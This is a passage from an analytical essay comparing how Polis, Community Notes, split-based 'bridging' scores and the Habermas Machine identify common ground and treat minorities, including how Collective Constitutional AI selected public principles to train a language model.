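| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 |
| Create a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |

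If the organisers had needed a single demand, choosing by the minimum would have favoured the inclusion of civil society, which participants ranked fourth, over the ceasefire, which they ranked first. The two minimums differ by two points, which could be a single vote in a group of 40.

The five messages to residents of the region show a larger difference. A call to end the occupation and settlement expansion had 84% approval in the group that supported it least, the lowest such figure of the five, but it ranked second. Recognising both peoples' right to self-determination had the highest, at 96%, but ranked fourth. Approval rates measure whether people accept a statement, but not whether it matters to them.

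Agreement of 84% or more on every side is impressive during a war, and many people had doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. But the participants were self-selected peacebuilders, so their views were probably much closer than those of the populations they came from. Konya and colleagues also published only selected results, including the joint statements intended for an outside audience, so readers can't tell how often the process failed to find agreement. They call the project a case study, and it had no comparison group.

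### Principles for training a model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis's product score to choose principles for training a language model. A sample of 1,002 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, wrote statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

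Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by the product of the groups' approval rates. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

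Every selected statement had an estimated approval of at least 72% in both groups, because its score was the product of the two approval rates, which can't exceed the lower of the two. A statement with 60% approval in each group would have scored 0.36 and failed, despite having a majority in both. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this process as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants chose would govern.

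The larger group couldn't have imposed its views on the smaller one either. The paper reports 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, and doesn't explain why these add up to more than 1,002. With groups in that proportion, a statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one would have had about 69% approval overall, but a score of only 0.19. Within each group, though, majorities did prevail. Up to 28% of a group could have withheld their support from a principle used to train the model.

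The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to survey questions were two to three points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

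These differences come from the constitution as a whole. There is no way to tell how much the product contributed, because Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on the statements with the highest overall approval for comparison. That list of statements might have been very similar to the one they used, since participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" were 75 percentage points apart.

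### Vague and undemanding statements

In all these projects, a statement may do well in every group because it has little content. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people with different views agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones, and that a measure based only on agreement may favour text too general to base a peace agreement on.

In the US guidelines, specific clauses did not always have less support than general ones. A clause in the conflict guidelines calling for regular updates had 92% support, while a specific ranking of medical sources, added on the advice of doctors, had 64%. But a detailed ban on revealing information that could endanger people in a war, such as their address or political beliefs, had 94%.

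Dong and colleagues tested the related idea that ambiguity helps a statement win support from opposing sides by postponing their disagreement. They treat a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would mean in practice. They have a language model write concrete cases, and 30 simulated people with different viewpoints judge whether the statement permits or prohibits each one. If $x$ is the average judgment, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the case scores $4x(1-x)$. This is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the judgments are evenly split. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over 40 to 60 cases.

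They applied the measure to four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They scored each statement's cross-group support as the lower of its approval rates in the two opinion groups. Between 63 and 133 statements per conversation had enough votes to include. Ambiguity had no stable positive association with support in any of the four conversations. In the one about energy, the association was negative, with a rank correlation between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of reasonable vote thresholds.

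They also looked at statements that the Habermas Machine wrote for small UK groups whose members started out on different sides. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more people slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. So vagueness made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents. This suggests that the minimum doesn't reward vague statements, but it may not penalise them much either. An average of the ratings would penalise them, because it falls when strong agreement becomes slight agreement.

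This evidence against the objection is useful but fairly weak. In a test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated judgments had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with real people's judgments, and nobody has checked them on Polis statements. If they are equally noisy there, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and support would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero even with 133 statements.

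The Polis statements also came from people who were mostly just giving their opinions. A language model that generates thousands of drafts and keeps the one with the highest minimum might find vague wordings that no participant would have written. And this measure of ambiguity wouldn't detect a statement that is clear but asks for very little.

Revel and colleagues also suggest that bridging may favour moderate comments over those of people with stronger ideological views. They imagine a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts that both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who once played for both. Those posts could be specific, but they would crowd out most of what either side wants to discuss. Grouping the same fans by age or city would probably promote different posts.

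## How the groups are defined

Organisers can fix the groups before anyone votes, or an algorithm can infer them from the votes. Two other approaches avoid a single division, one by averaging over many ways of splitting the participants and the other by placing everyone on a continuous scale.

### Categories fixed in advance

Remesh's organisers choose the categories themselves. They have to ask participants about their traits and recruit enough people in each category. In return, they can announce the groups in advance, anyone can check which group they are in, and nobody can shift a boundary by voting strategically. (The choice of categories also has political effects, which are a separate question.)

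A language model can choose the categories too. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which presents a method for modelling the spread of opinion in a population, gives a model a survey question, a country and a list of census attributes (education, religion and ethnicity). The model selects the attributes most likely to produce different perspectives on that question. Religion can therefore define the groups for one question and education for another, but this depends on the model accurately predicting which attributes divide opinion.

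That knowledge may be poor. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares survey respondents with "personas", which are language models answering as people with given demographic profiles. In 110 comparisons of two demographic groups' support for a position, the personas matched the direction of the survey's gap 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. An organiser who lets a model propose the groups should use real votes to check that the groups disagree.

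Another difficulty is that each person belongs to several categories at once. The US guidelines project handled this by checking 19 overlapping segments separately, but this can miss an objection shared by people who combine two traits. Suppose that a statement has these approval rates in four groups of equal size:

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40% | 80% |
| Older | 80% | 40% |

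Approval is 60% among younger people, older people, religious people and non-religious people alike. Only crossing the two traits reveals the groups at 40%.

Crossing traits quickly produces too many groups. Six traits with three categories each give 18 overlapping segments but $3^6=729$ combinations, so a sample of 1,000 people would average fewer than 1.4 people per combination. With groups that small, the group rule is almost the same as the individual rule and just as sensitive to errors in single predictions.

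### How much demographics explain

Demographic groups are most useful when people in the same group tend to agree. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, provides a measure of this by predicting European Social Survey respondents' answers to 42 questions in 30 countries from their age, gender, education, income and left–right position. Within countries, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, so these traits together accounted for about 4% of the variation. The other four traits would probably explain even less without left–right position, which is itself a political opinion.

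These were linear predictions, which miss differences that appear only when traits combine. But people matched on several traits don't agree much either. In the survey used by *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, two respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options only 4–8% of the time. This shows how varied each group is, but not how far apart the groups are, since people from different groups may match just as rarely. Two personas with the same profile chose the same pair 46–47% of the time, so an organiser who used personas to predict approval would think the groups were far more united than they are.

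Opinions about AI show a similar pattern. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that gender, education and cultural region are the most consistent predictors of what people ask for. Age, one of the traits in the US guidelines project, matters only occasionally. The effects are small. For example, people with graduate degrees were more likely to ask for truthfulness (regression coefficient 0.107) and prudence (0.119), and less likely to ask for politeness (−0.112).

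Political affiliation seems to be more informative. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how much different kinds of information about a person help a model predict that person's ratings. Combined demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement, except on a dataset of opinion surveys that included political affiliation, which was highly predictive. On the other datasets with demographic information, the demographics contained less useful information than a "value profile", a short description that a model writes from examples of the person's ratings.

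Demographic groups can still be useful. If 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size approve of a statement, group membership accounts for 4% of the variation in votes. A person's group would not reliably predict their vote, but approval in the worst-off group is ten points below the average, and the group rule would respond to that gap. The other 96% of the variation lies within the groups, and averaging each group's votes hides it. If a statement's opponents are spread evenly across the groups, every group has the same approval rate, and the group rule gives the statement the same score as the average objective.

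### How Polis finds clusters

Polis instead derives its groups from votes, just as some methods for training language models learn types of preference from the training data. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to find groups in a conversation. Small and colleagues describe the four steps Polis uses.

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" is 1, "disagree" is −1 and "pass" is 0. It then removes participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle of the opinion map. Small and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

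The threshold excludes many people. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each in *It Takes Three to Converse*. A quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and fewer than one in ten returned for a second. Unless they have voted on every available statement, participants below the threshold belong to no group, so their votes don't affect the group-informed consensus score.

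Most people don't vote on every statement, but the next step requires a complete table of votes. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed and 40 disagreed, with agreement counted as 1 and disagreement as −1, everyone who never voted on it gets 0.2. Grossi (2026) objects in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

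The filled-in values can outnumber the real votes. Gelauff reports that the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with a short list of statements, and on 15% in open-ended ones. The filled-in values affect which group each participant is placed in, but Polis calculates each group's approval rate from real votes only.

**Projecting to two dimensions.** In a conversation with 100 statements, each participant's row of votes is a point in a 100-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the plane with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points, then moves each point to the nearest place on that plane. On the resulting map, people who voted alike are usually close together.

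A participant whose missing votes are often filled in with averages lands near the centre of the map. To compensate, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the centre.

Flattening the space discards a lot of information. In a conversation about regulating Uber in Taiwan, the first dimension captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so more than 70% had no influence on the groups. The first dimension separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, which was probably the most important division. But a smaller disagreement can't produce a group unless it shows up on the map. Grossi adds that PCA isn't designed for binary data such as approval votes, and suggests developing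 methods that limit the loss of information and represent participants fairly.

**Clustering.** Polis divides the map into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. It tries to minimise

$$\sum_{g=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in g}\lVert x_i-\mu_g\rVert^2,$$

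where $x_i$ is person $i$'s position and $\mu_g$ is the centre of group $g$. To save computation, Polis first forms 100 small clusters and then combines them into two, three, four or five groups.

Polis chooses between these numbers of groups using the silhouette score. Let $a_i$ be person $i$'s average distance from the other members of the same group, and $b_i$ the average distance from members of the nearest other group. The person's score is $(b_i-a_i)/\max(a_i,b_i)$, which is close to 1 for someone who clearly belongs to their group and negative for someone closer to another group. Polis selects the number of groups with the best average score, but switches to a new number only after it has had the best average score four times in a row.

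### What the clusters miss

Polis always forms at least two groups, so it divides even participants who agree on nearly everything. This may have happened to some extent in the conversation that produced principles for Anthropic's model, where most statements had broad support. In such cases, the worst-off group may just be the slightly less enthusiastic half.

K-means can also divide a large group without giving a separate group to someone who is far from everyone else. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) explains why this can happen when an algorithm minimises a sum of distances. Suppose that 50 people are at position 0 on a line, 50 are at 2, and one is at 8. If the person at 8 has a separate group, the squared distances from people to their group's mean add up to 100. If the people at 0 are separated from everyone else, the total is about 35, so with two groups k-means puts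 the person at 8 with the people at 2. With three groups, the person at 8 would be separate, but most Polis conversations end with two.

Even the number of groups is fragile. Polis recalculates them as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend on the order of events as well as on the final votes. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups directly from the final votes, keeping the other settings the same:

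| Number of groups | Conversations, as reported by Polis | Conversations, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two numbers matched in 70 of the 112 conversations where both were available. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff, who doesn't argue that the new numbers are more correct, could not recover the membership of the original groups from the exported data. This makes it hard for an outsider to verify that a statement did well in every group.

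The votes aren't a random sample either. Polis is designed to show a statement more often if it is new, if people tend to agree with it, or if it separates participants on the map. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise alike, one that everyone agreed with should get 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with. But Gelauff found that a bug gave all statements equal weight from March 2025 to July 2026.

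Despite these problems, clustering can find divisions that the organisers didn't anticipate, without asking anyone for personal information. The Computational Democracy Project also defends k-means as relatively predictable and easy to interpret, although limited in the patterns it can find. The main alternative to a better clustering algorithm is to stop relying on a single clustering. The project's *Opinion Group* mentions that organisers could define groups by people's responses to a few hand-selected statements. A more recent proposal does this with every statement.

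### Splits made by the statements themselves

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, argue that any single division of participants into groups may miss important disagreements. They treat the people who approve of a statement as one group and those who disapprove as another, so a conversation with 100 statements gives 100 ways of splitting the participants. A statement is bridging if it does well on both sides of many splits.

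Let $S$ contain $m$ statements. For each statement $t$, let $w_t$ be the share of participants who approve of it. Write $a_{s\mid t}$ for the approval rate of statement $s$ among the people who approve of $t$, and $a_{s\mid\bar t}$ for its approval rate among those who disapprove. The score is

$$B(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\in S} b\!\left(a_{s\mid t},\,a_{s\mid\bar t};\,w_t\right),$$

where $b$ is a function, such as the minimum or the product, that turns the two rates into one number.

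In their small example, participants 1 to 4 approve of $s$, participants 1 and 5 approve of $t$, and participant 6 approves of neither. One of $t$'s two approvers and three of $t$'s four disapprovers approve of $s$. For this split, the minimum of the two approval rates is 0.5 and their product is 0.375. With more statements, the method repeats this calculation for each split and averages the results.

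Blair and colleagues prove that a scoring rule has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Swapping the participants' identities doesn't change the score.
- Replacing every participant with the same number of copies doesn't change the score.
- If two sets of statements are combined, the new score is the average of the scores based on each set, weighted by the number of statements.

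The first two are hard to dispute. The third matters most, because it excludes any rule that relies on patterns across several statements at once, as clustering does. Someone who thinks that opinion groups consist of people who share a whole set of views would have no reason to accept the third.

Averaging over splits also makes this objective different from protecting the worst-off group. If a statement has 80% approval on both sides of nine splits but only 10% on one side of a tenth, the average of the minimums is still 0.73. Taking the lowest score over all splits would not work either, because another statement may say the opposite of $s$. Most people who approve that statement would reject $s$, so the score of $s$ would be close to zero even if 95% of all participants supported it.

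### Equal rates or equal numbers

Blair and colleagues also use a simple example to show that the minimum and the product reward different kinds of support. Suppose that a population of 100 consists of a group of 70 and a group of 30, and that 60 people approve of a statement:

| Approvers in the larger group | Approvers in the smaller group | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
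| 30 of 70 (43%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With total approval fixed, the minimum is highest when the approval rates are equal, and the product is highest when the numbers of approvers are equal. Blair and colleagues call the first idea proportionality and the second connectivity. The product is the number of connections (pairs of approvers from different groups), which is $30\times30=900$ in the second row and $42\times18=756$ in the first.

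They develop a scoring rule from each idea. The one based on connectivity, called pairwise disagreement, uses

$$b=4\,w_t(1-w_t)\,a_{s\mid t}\,a_{s\mid\bar t}.$$

The factor $4w_t(1-w_t)$ is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a 90/10 split, so lopsided splits count for less. The total score is proportional to the sum you get by finding the fraction of statements on which each pair of $s$'s approvers disagree, then adding up these fractions. A statement therefore scores high if it has many approvers who disagree about other things.

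The proportional rule uses a weighted mean of the two approval rates, with a parameter $p$ that moves it from overall approval ($p=1$) to the lower of the two rates ($p=-\infty$). The main experiments use $p=-\infty$, so the score is the lower rate averaged over all splits.

### Tests on elections and Polis data

Blair and colleagues compared both rules with their own implementation of the Polis method. They first used ballots from 2,597 voters in the 2002 French presidential election and 2,836 in the 2007 election, who could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The ballots are complete, so missing votes can't explain differences between the rankings.

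In 2002, the Polis method and the average minimum both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval, while pairwise disagreement chose Lionel Jospin, with 40%. The results for 2007 were much further apart:

| Candidate in 2007 | Approval | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Rank by average minimum | Rank by Polis method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 47% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Royal | 41% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
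| Laguiller | 43% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Besancenot | 22% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Voynet | 16% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

François Bayrou, a centrist, had broad support, but the Polis method ranked him 11th of 12 candidates. Its first choice had less approval than Bayrou, from voters who were more alike. (An approval rate of 43% is surprising for Arlette Laguiller, a Trotskyist who won 1.3% of the national vote that year, so the dataset may have mislabelled this candidate. The comparison between methods doesn't depend on the name.)

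The low rank is a failure for a method meant to find common ground, but it is also the most extreme case in these tests. The three methods produced similar rankings and usually agreed on the winner in three smaller datasets, each with between 60 and 82 voters. Two of these came from separate groups of voters in a poster competition in San Sebastián, and the third came from a vote on tutorials at the Czech Technical University. In one of the poster groups, the Polis method chose an item with less approval and less varied supporters than the other two methods' choice.

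Blair and colleagues judge winners by their approval and by how much their approvers disagree with each other. These criteria favor the pairwise disagreement rule, because its score is proportional to the square of the approval rate multiplied by the same measure of disagreement. The rule can therefore never choose a candidate who does worse than another on both criteria. The average minimum has no such built-in advantage, so its choice of Bayrou is more informative.

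### What happens when votes are missing

The second experiment kept between 5% and 95% of the votes in the French ballots and used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely each method's new ranking matched its ranking on the full data. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Each condition had 20 trials.

When votes were missing at random, both new rules produced rankings close to their full-data rankings, while the Polis method became noticeably less reliable once more than half of the votes were missing. Blair and colleagues then simulated Polis's system for deciding which statements to show. At low observation rates, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with its full-data ranking in both elections, while the new rules' rankings stayed stable. The median Polis dataset in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, contains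 15.5% of possible votes, which is within the range where the Polis method did badly.

The experiment probably exaggerates how badly Polis does with sparse votes, because real conversations usually have far more items to vote on. With 12 or 16 candidates, a voter who keeps 15.5% of their votes has only about two left, far fewer than the seven Polis requires. If votes go missing at random, a strict seven-vote rule would leave about 17 of the 2,597 voters in 2002 and two of the 2,836 in 2007. Without the rule, the algorithm would have to group people using about two votes each. The median conversation in Gelauff's data had 128 statements, so 15.5% would be about 20 votes per person.

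Blair and colleagues checked their Polis implementation on a real conversation with 371 statements. Their scores matched the official ones almost exactly when they used Polis's own groups. When they clustered the same votes themselves, following the Polis method as closely as they could, the rank correlation with the official scores fell to 0.93. That is still high, but one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of clusters may therefore decide which statement wins, even if it makes little difference to most statements.

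Further tests measured only whether a method still picked its original winner after some votes were removed. Pairwise disagreement kept its winner most often. The average minimum did about as well as the Polis method on the 2002 ballots and much better on the 2007 ones. Changing $p$ had little effect on the stability of the full ranking, but values closer to the average tended to preserve the 2002 winner more often.

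Blair and colleagues also prove that both rules become accurate with enough participants, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements. They acknowledge that the guarantee may require more people than current platforms have. Their formula for pairwise disagreement requires over 1.6 billion participants for 54 statements, with at least 15.7% of votes observed on each and a margin of error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The experiments suggest that far fewer are enough in practice.

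### A minimum-wage conversation

A final test used a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters, 54 statements and 15.7% of the possible votes. Each method chose a different winner:

| Method | Winning statement, in summary | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Inequality needs action, and this is an imperfect but good start | 72% |
| Average minimum | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
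| Polis method | Prices will rise, and customers may spend less | 59% |

The statement that won under the average minimum had more approval and more varied approvers than the Polis winner. Blair and colleagues argue that the distribution of its supporters also makes it look the most bridging. But nobody asked the participants which statement they would accept as common ground, and a reader could reasonably see the livable-wage statement as taking one side.

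The method uses only votes, so it can't distinguish between ideological disagreement, differences in how much people care, and strategic voting. It also depends on the statements reflecting real divisions. Twenty versions of the same complaint would create twenty similar splits, and off-topic statements would add irrelevant ones. Blair and colleagues suggest having moderators or language models give less weight to off-topic statements and platitudes, though this would reintroduce some of the discretion the method was meant to avoid.

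This dependence is a particular problem for a system choosing among AI-written drafts. Drafts based on the same opinions may all split the participants in much the same way, so it would probably be better to define the splits using earlier votes on statements that people wrote themselves.

Blair and colleagues identify two other limits. Because the method analyzes statements in pairs, it can't distinguish a population with many different opinions from one with a few opposed camps. It also gives shared disapproval as much weight as shared approval when measuring similarity. This makes sense for statements that someone could reverse by adding "not", but less so for elections, where two people may reject the same candidate for opposite reasons.

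### A continuous scale of viewpoints

Community Notes, whose scoring formula the Israeli–Palestinian project borrowed, uses past ratings to place each rater and each note on a scale of their main disagreement, rather than dividing people into groups, as Konya and colleagues describe. If a note is at 0.8, the model adds 0.4 to the predicted rating from a rater at 0.5 and subtracts 0.4 from the predicted rating from a rater at −0.5. This avoids an arbitrary boundary between two people with nearly identical views, but it requires a history of ratings and protects people only from disagreements along the main scale. If a small group objects to a note for an unrelated reason, its low ratings reduce the note's score roughly in proportion to the group's size, much as they would under the average objective.

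## How small minorities fare under each objective

A minority of a few people often has no group of its own in the partition. Whether an egalitarian objective helps such a minority depends on where the group boundaries fall and on who else objects. Suppose that 100 people belong to two large blocs, A and B, a minority M of six people, and a lone dissenter D. An algorithm has clustered D with bloc A and M with bloc B. Their approvals of two statements are:

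| | Members | Cluster | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 59 | First | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Dissenter D | 1 | First | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Bloc B | 34 | Second | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minority M | 6 | Second | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Everyone outside M prefers statement 1, bloc A by 0.20 and the others by 0.10. The members of M reject statement 1 and find statement 2 just about acceptable. D dislikes both. The rules score the statements as follows:

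| Rule | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.72 | 0.59 | Statement 1 |
| Worst-off group, two clusters | 0.61 | 0.59 | Statement 1 |
| Worst-off group, M as a third group | 0.10 | 0.55 | Statement 2 |
| Worst-off group, M and D each as a group | 0.10 | 0.05 | Statement 1 |
| Worst-off individual | 0.10 | 0.05 | Statement 1 |
| Worst-off individual, if D had not taken part | 0.10 | 0.55 | Statement 2 |

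### Minorities inside and across groups

With two clusters, the group rule averages M's six low scores with bloc B's 34 higher ones. This lowers the second cluster's average for statement 1 from 0.70 to 0.61, but statement 1 still beats statement 2. An organiser could truthfully report average approval of at least 0.61 in every group, even though six people rate the statement 0.10.

M comes close to changing the result. Statement 2 would win if eight of the 40 people in the second cluster belonged to M, instead of six. But M has this much influence partly because the algorithm put all six members in the less satisfied cluster. The lowest group average for statement 1 would have been 0.70 if the algorithm had put them all with bloc A, and 0.65 if it had put three in each cluster. The lowest average for statement 2 would have stayed at 0.59 in both cases.

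A minority spread evenly over the two clusters would need about 20 members to change the winner, compared with eight for one concentrated in the second cluster. Clusters tend to follow the main disagreement in a conversation, which can leave a minority split between them. Wheelchair users, for example, may be spread across both political camps, so a statement about public transport that ignores them would lose only a little approval in each. The group rule can protect them only if someone defines them as a group, which requires knowing that they share an objection.

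### One dissenter against six

The worst-off-individual objective doesn't use groups, so no grouping can hide M. But it also picks statement 1, because D's approval of statement 2 is the lowest score in the table. Switching from statement 1 to statement 2 would lower D's approval by 0.10 and raise that of six other people by 0.45 each. The size of these changes doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the lowest score under each statement, 0.10 for statement 1 and 0.05 for statement 2. Leximin gives the same result because the lowest scores aren't tied. A small prediction error could also change the result. If the model had put D's approval of statement 2 at 0.11, statement 2 would have won.

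Making D a group of one has the same effect under the group rule. M loses with two groups, wins with three and loses again with four, so dividing people more finely doesn't steadily improve M's position.

Something similar happens as the objective moves from the average to the minimum. If the designer applies the isoelastic formula to all 100 individual scores, statement 1 wins when inequality aversion ($\alpha$) is low, statement 2 wins when $\alpha$ is between about 1.9 and 3.5, and statement 1 wins again above that. In the middle range, six people at 0.10 together count for more than one at 0.05, and each of the six still counts for much more than a satisfied member of a bloc. The exact range depends on the numbers in this example, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which $\alpha$ to choose. Still, the example shows that the strictest egalitarian rule isn't always best for a small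 minority, even without groups.

### How much influence a tiny group has

When M is a separate group, each member contributes a sixth of its average, while each person in the first cluster contributes a sixtieth. The rule is meant to give members of small groups more weight, but this makes the result noisier. If the 100 people are a sample from a larger public, six yes-or-no votes estimate a group's approval rate with a standard error of up to 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 60 votes. A tiny group may therefore have the lowest approval in the sample by chance.

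Polis reduces the influence of tiny groups through the smoothing in its group-informed consensus score (the added 1 and 2), which makes the estimated approval rate of a unanimous group depend on its size:

| Votes from the group | All disagree | All agree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 6 |
| 500 | 1/502 | 501/502 | 501 |

Polis multiplies these estimates across groups, so a group that casts $N$ votes can change a statement's score by a factor of at most $N+1$. According to the Computational Democracy Project, even a single small group can keep the score from being high if it is united in opposition. This is clearly true of a group of five, because if all five disagree, the score can't exceed 1/7 even if everyone else agrees, but a group of one has less power. Suppose that one statement has 90% approval in both of two large groups and another has 60% in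 both. The products are 0.81 and 0.36, so a third group can reverse the order only if it changes their ratio by a factor of more than 2.25. Two voters who agree with each other can do this, but a single voter can't.

The smoothing also limits the damage someone like D can do. If D formed a group of one and voted against both statements, Polis would multiply both scores by 1/3, which would not change the winner.

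A fixed cut-off changes how small groups fare. The project that chose principles for Anthropic's model used a cut-off of 0.723. A statement would have failed if one of the groups had cast only one vote on it, even an "agree", because 2/3 is below the cut-off.

Missing votes weaken small groups further. In open-ended Polis conversations, the median participant votes on about 15% of the statements. If each member of M independently voted on that share, a typical statement would get about one vote from M, and about 38% would get none. For statements with no votes from M, Polis sets M's approval to the default of ½, whereas six votes against would have made it 1/8. A minority can lose most of its influence just because few of its members saw the statement.

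### Minority opinions in the Habermas Machine

Some of the best evidence on minorities in real groups comes from the Habermas Machine, which uses neither egalitarian objective. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is built from two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. One version writes 16 candidate statements and the other scores them for each participant, as in the 2022 pipeline.

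The system turns each participant's scores into a ranking and combines the rankings with the Schulze method. For each pair of candidates, this method counts how many participants rank one above the other. If one candidate beats every other head-to-head, it wins. If the results form a cycle, so that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the method compares chains of victories by the weakest victory in each.

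In the experiments, participants ranked several statements chosen in this way and wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques to write revised statements, which the participants then ranked.

A ranking records which statement someone prefers but not by how much. In the 100-person example, statement 1 would win 94 to 6 even if M's approval of it were zero. In theory, then, this rule protects a small minority less than either egalitarian objective could.

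In the main experiments, 1,692 UK participants in 349 groups of up to five completed 1,047 rounds. Group members started on different sides in about 77% of the rounds. To measure each side's influence on the text, the researchers used a language model to turn every opinion and group statement into a vector. They projected these vectors onto a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated which weighted average of the members' positions best matched the statement's position.

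Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03) in the revised statements. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority.

On a scale where the majority's opinion is +1 and the minority's is −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at +0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at +0.28. The revised text is therefore closer to the middle but still on the majority's side. The measure is fairly rough. The positions of people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of where they stood, and a statement may reflect a minority's opinion without the minority approving of it. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators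 in whether they included the minority view, but they thought the machine was better at capturing the majority's.

Participants changed their own positions in ways that enlarged the majority in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. The tendency to join the majority is probably stronger than these figures suggest, because majorities had more members who could switch, and minorities would have grown more often if everyone had been equally likely to do so. The shift towards the majority could reflect persuasion rather than pressure. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when they saw more majority-leaning statements.

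The same team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and found similarly high endorsement and a similar increase in agreement.

### Why a majority rule gave minorities some weight

One likely reason is that the minority's influence comes mostly from the drafting. The language model is given every opinion before it writes, so its candidates may already be compromises, and a majority vote among compromises can't do a minority much harm. The critique round gives dissenters a second chance to change the text. But the experiments didn't compare the Schulze method with an egalitarian rule, so they can't show whether minorities would have done better under one. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that a designer could change the voting step to explicitly amplify minority voices. They also acknowledge that the system had no mechanism for making candidates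 diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

Chooi and colleagues object that a good average doesn't guarantee that minorities fare well. They call the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" and give an example in which a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins, because the method is designed so that the number of near-identical copies of a statement doesn't affect the result.

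Both egalitarian objectives can avoid this result, but the group rule does so reliably only if the insulted people have a group of their own. Maximizing the average would often avoid it too. If 51 people each prefer the insult by 0.02 and 49 each lose 0.50 from it, the neutral statements have a much higher average. The minority suffers in this case because rankings leave out how strongly people feel.

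Chooi and colleagues also tested several voting rules on six political topics, with rankings from 100 simulated voters. They measured how far each winner fell short of a standard called the proportional veto core, which lets a coalition block statements in proportion to its size. On abortion, the mean shortfall was 0.011 for the Schulze method, 0.061 for a randomly chosen statement and 0.001 for a rule designed to meet the standard. On the other five topics, the Schulze method's shortfall was at most 0.004. The Schulze method did worse than the specialised rule, but serious failures seem to have been rare in these data.

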